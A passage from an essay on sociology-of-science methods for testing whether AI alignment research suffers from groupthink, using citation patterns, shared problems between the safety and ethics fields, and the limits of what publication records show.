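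| Contradictory: by chance | 150 | 75 | 25 | 250 |

Supporters give 12 percent of their citations to contradictory works, compared with the 30 percent expected by chance if conclusions didn't matter, so their odds of citing an opponent are about a third of the chance level. Critics give 50 percent of their citations to supportive works, compared with 60 percent by chance, so their odds are two thirds of the chance level. Both sides cite each other less than expected, but supporters do so by a wider margin. With real data, the analyst should calculate the chance figures by shuffling the stance codes among works of the same type and year.

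The next step is to separate the effect of a paper's stance from the effect of its authors' membership in the field. If alignment researchers neglect outside work regardless of its conclusions, the field is insular, but this isn't a sign of groupthink. If they freely cite outsiders who support their views and neglect critics even within the field, the neglect depends on what a paper concludes. Greenberg's two neglected papers, which came from a laboratory whose other work was much cited, fit this second pattern.

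Someone also has to read the 72 citations to contradictory works and sort the replies from the dismissals. A citation counts as a reply if the paper describes the critic's argument and gives a reason or evidence against it. It counts as a dismissal if the paper mentions the work only to set it aside, for example in a list of people who "remain sceptical". If 50 of the 72 were replies, supporters would really be debating their critics, even if they cited fewer opponents than chance predicts. If only five were, the charge of groupthink would be more plausible. Whoever reads the citations should also note any that misreport a critic's view, and any later papers that cite a cautious guess as fact.

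A low rate of answers could have causes other than groupthink. A thorough reply in 2023 might have settled the matter, so that later authors saw no need to repeat it. Or the authors may not have known about the criticism. The analyst can partly check this, because an author who discussed a critical post in the comments and then left it out of three papers knew about it. Introductory posts and course reading lists deserve particular attention because they could play the same role as reviews in Greenberg's network.

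Finally, the analyst would need to do the same for a dispute in mainstream machine learning, such as whether large language models gain new abilities suddenly or only seem to because of how researchers score the tests. If researchers there fail to cite their opponents just as often, selective citation is common in the wider discipline.

### Separate people working on shared problems

The test works best when two groups study the same problem, because a difference in topic then can't explain why they don't cite each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such problems among 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They drew up lists of the risks that each field studies and the remedies it proposes. One of them then labeled every paper with up to three risks and up to three remedies from both fields' lists.

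They highlight seven risks that both fields address: systems that nobody can interpret, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor information about training data, data that change after training, and malicious use. They also find at least five shared ways to reduce such risks, most strikingly the effort to learn and model human values. Researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same work. Ethics researchers mostly use explanations of a model's decisions to hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want explanations that prevent the failure.

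Safety and ethics research hardly overlap on other topics. Safety researchers almost never use participatory methods, which involve the people affected by a system in its design. Ethics researchers in the sample didn't study monitoring a model's written reasoning.

The wording of the two sets of abstracts has become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Their evidence for overlap is also limited because one person did the coding, from titles and abstracts alone. The analysis has no third field for comparison either, and any two branches of AI research would probably share an interest in benchmarks and interpretability.

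Still, the division in coauthorship data makes it plausible that these are separate groups of people working on overlapping problems. If so, specialisation explains only part of the separation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe other ways it can persist. In "disengagement", researchers avoid comparing the two agendas and say they prefer to get on with technical work. In "compartmentalized coexistence", both groups attend the same events but talk past each other, so one may reinvent what the other already has. Neither pattern requires pressure to agree within a group.

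They didn't measure citations between the two fields, but their labelled dataset is public and would make this fairly easy. An analyst could take the safety and ethics papers on unreliable benchmarks, for instance, and count how often each group cites the other's earlier work. If safety authors rarely cited relevant ethics papers, a difference in topic would be a poor explanation. To look for groupthink, the analyst would also have to check whether safety authors cited ethics papers that agreed with them more often than those that didn't.

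### What publication records leave out

Self-censorship is one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, but citations don't record views that people keep to themselves. They can also miss results that go unpublished. In the drug–gene literature, 93 percent of published findings agreed on the direction of an effect, but only 41 percent of the effects in data collected by robots held across conditions. Danchev and colleagues say that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suspect that scientists leave results that contradict earlier work unpublished. If an alignment researcher dropped a draft after a friend's discouraging reaction, citation data wouldn't show that either.

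When researchers argue in private, their group can look more prone to groupthink than it is. If five colleagues argue about a paper for months in a shared document, fix its weakest points and then publish it together, the publication record looks the same as if they had never questioned the idea. Company researchers may also have objections that they can't publish because the objections depend on confidential results.

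Publication records also don't show whether someone left the field because they disagreed with it. A dissenter's publications stop, just as they would if the person had left for a better-paid job or to raise children, and the remaining authors look more united than the group did before. An analyst who starts from the current members of a forum or laboratory will miss these people entirely.

People who never joined a field are the hardest to count. The outsiders who entered a subfield after a star scientist's death could presumably have done the work earlier, but until they entered, publication records would not have shown that anything was keeping them out.
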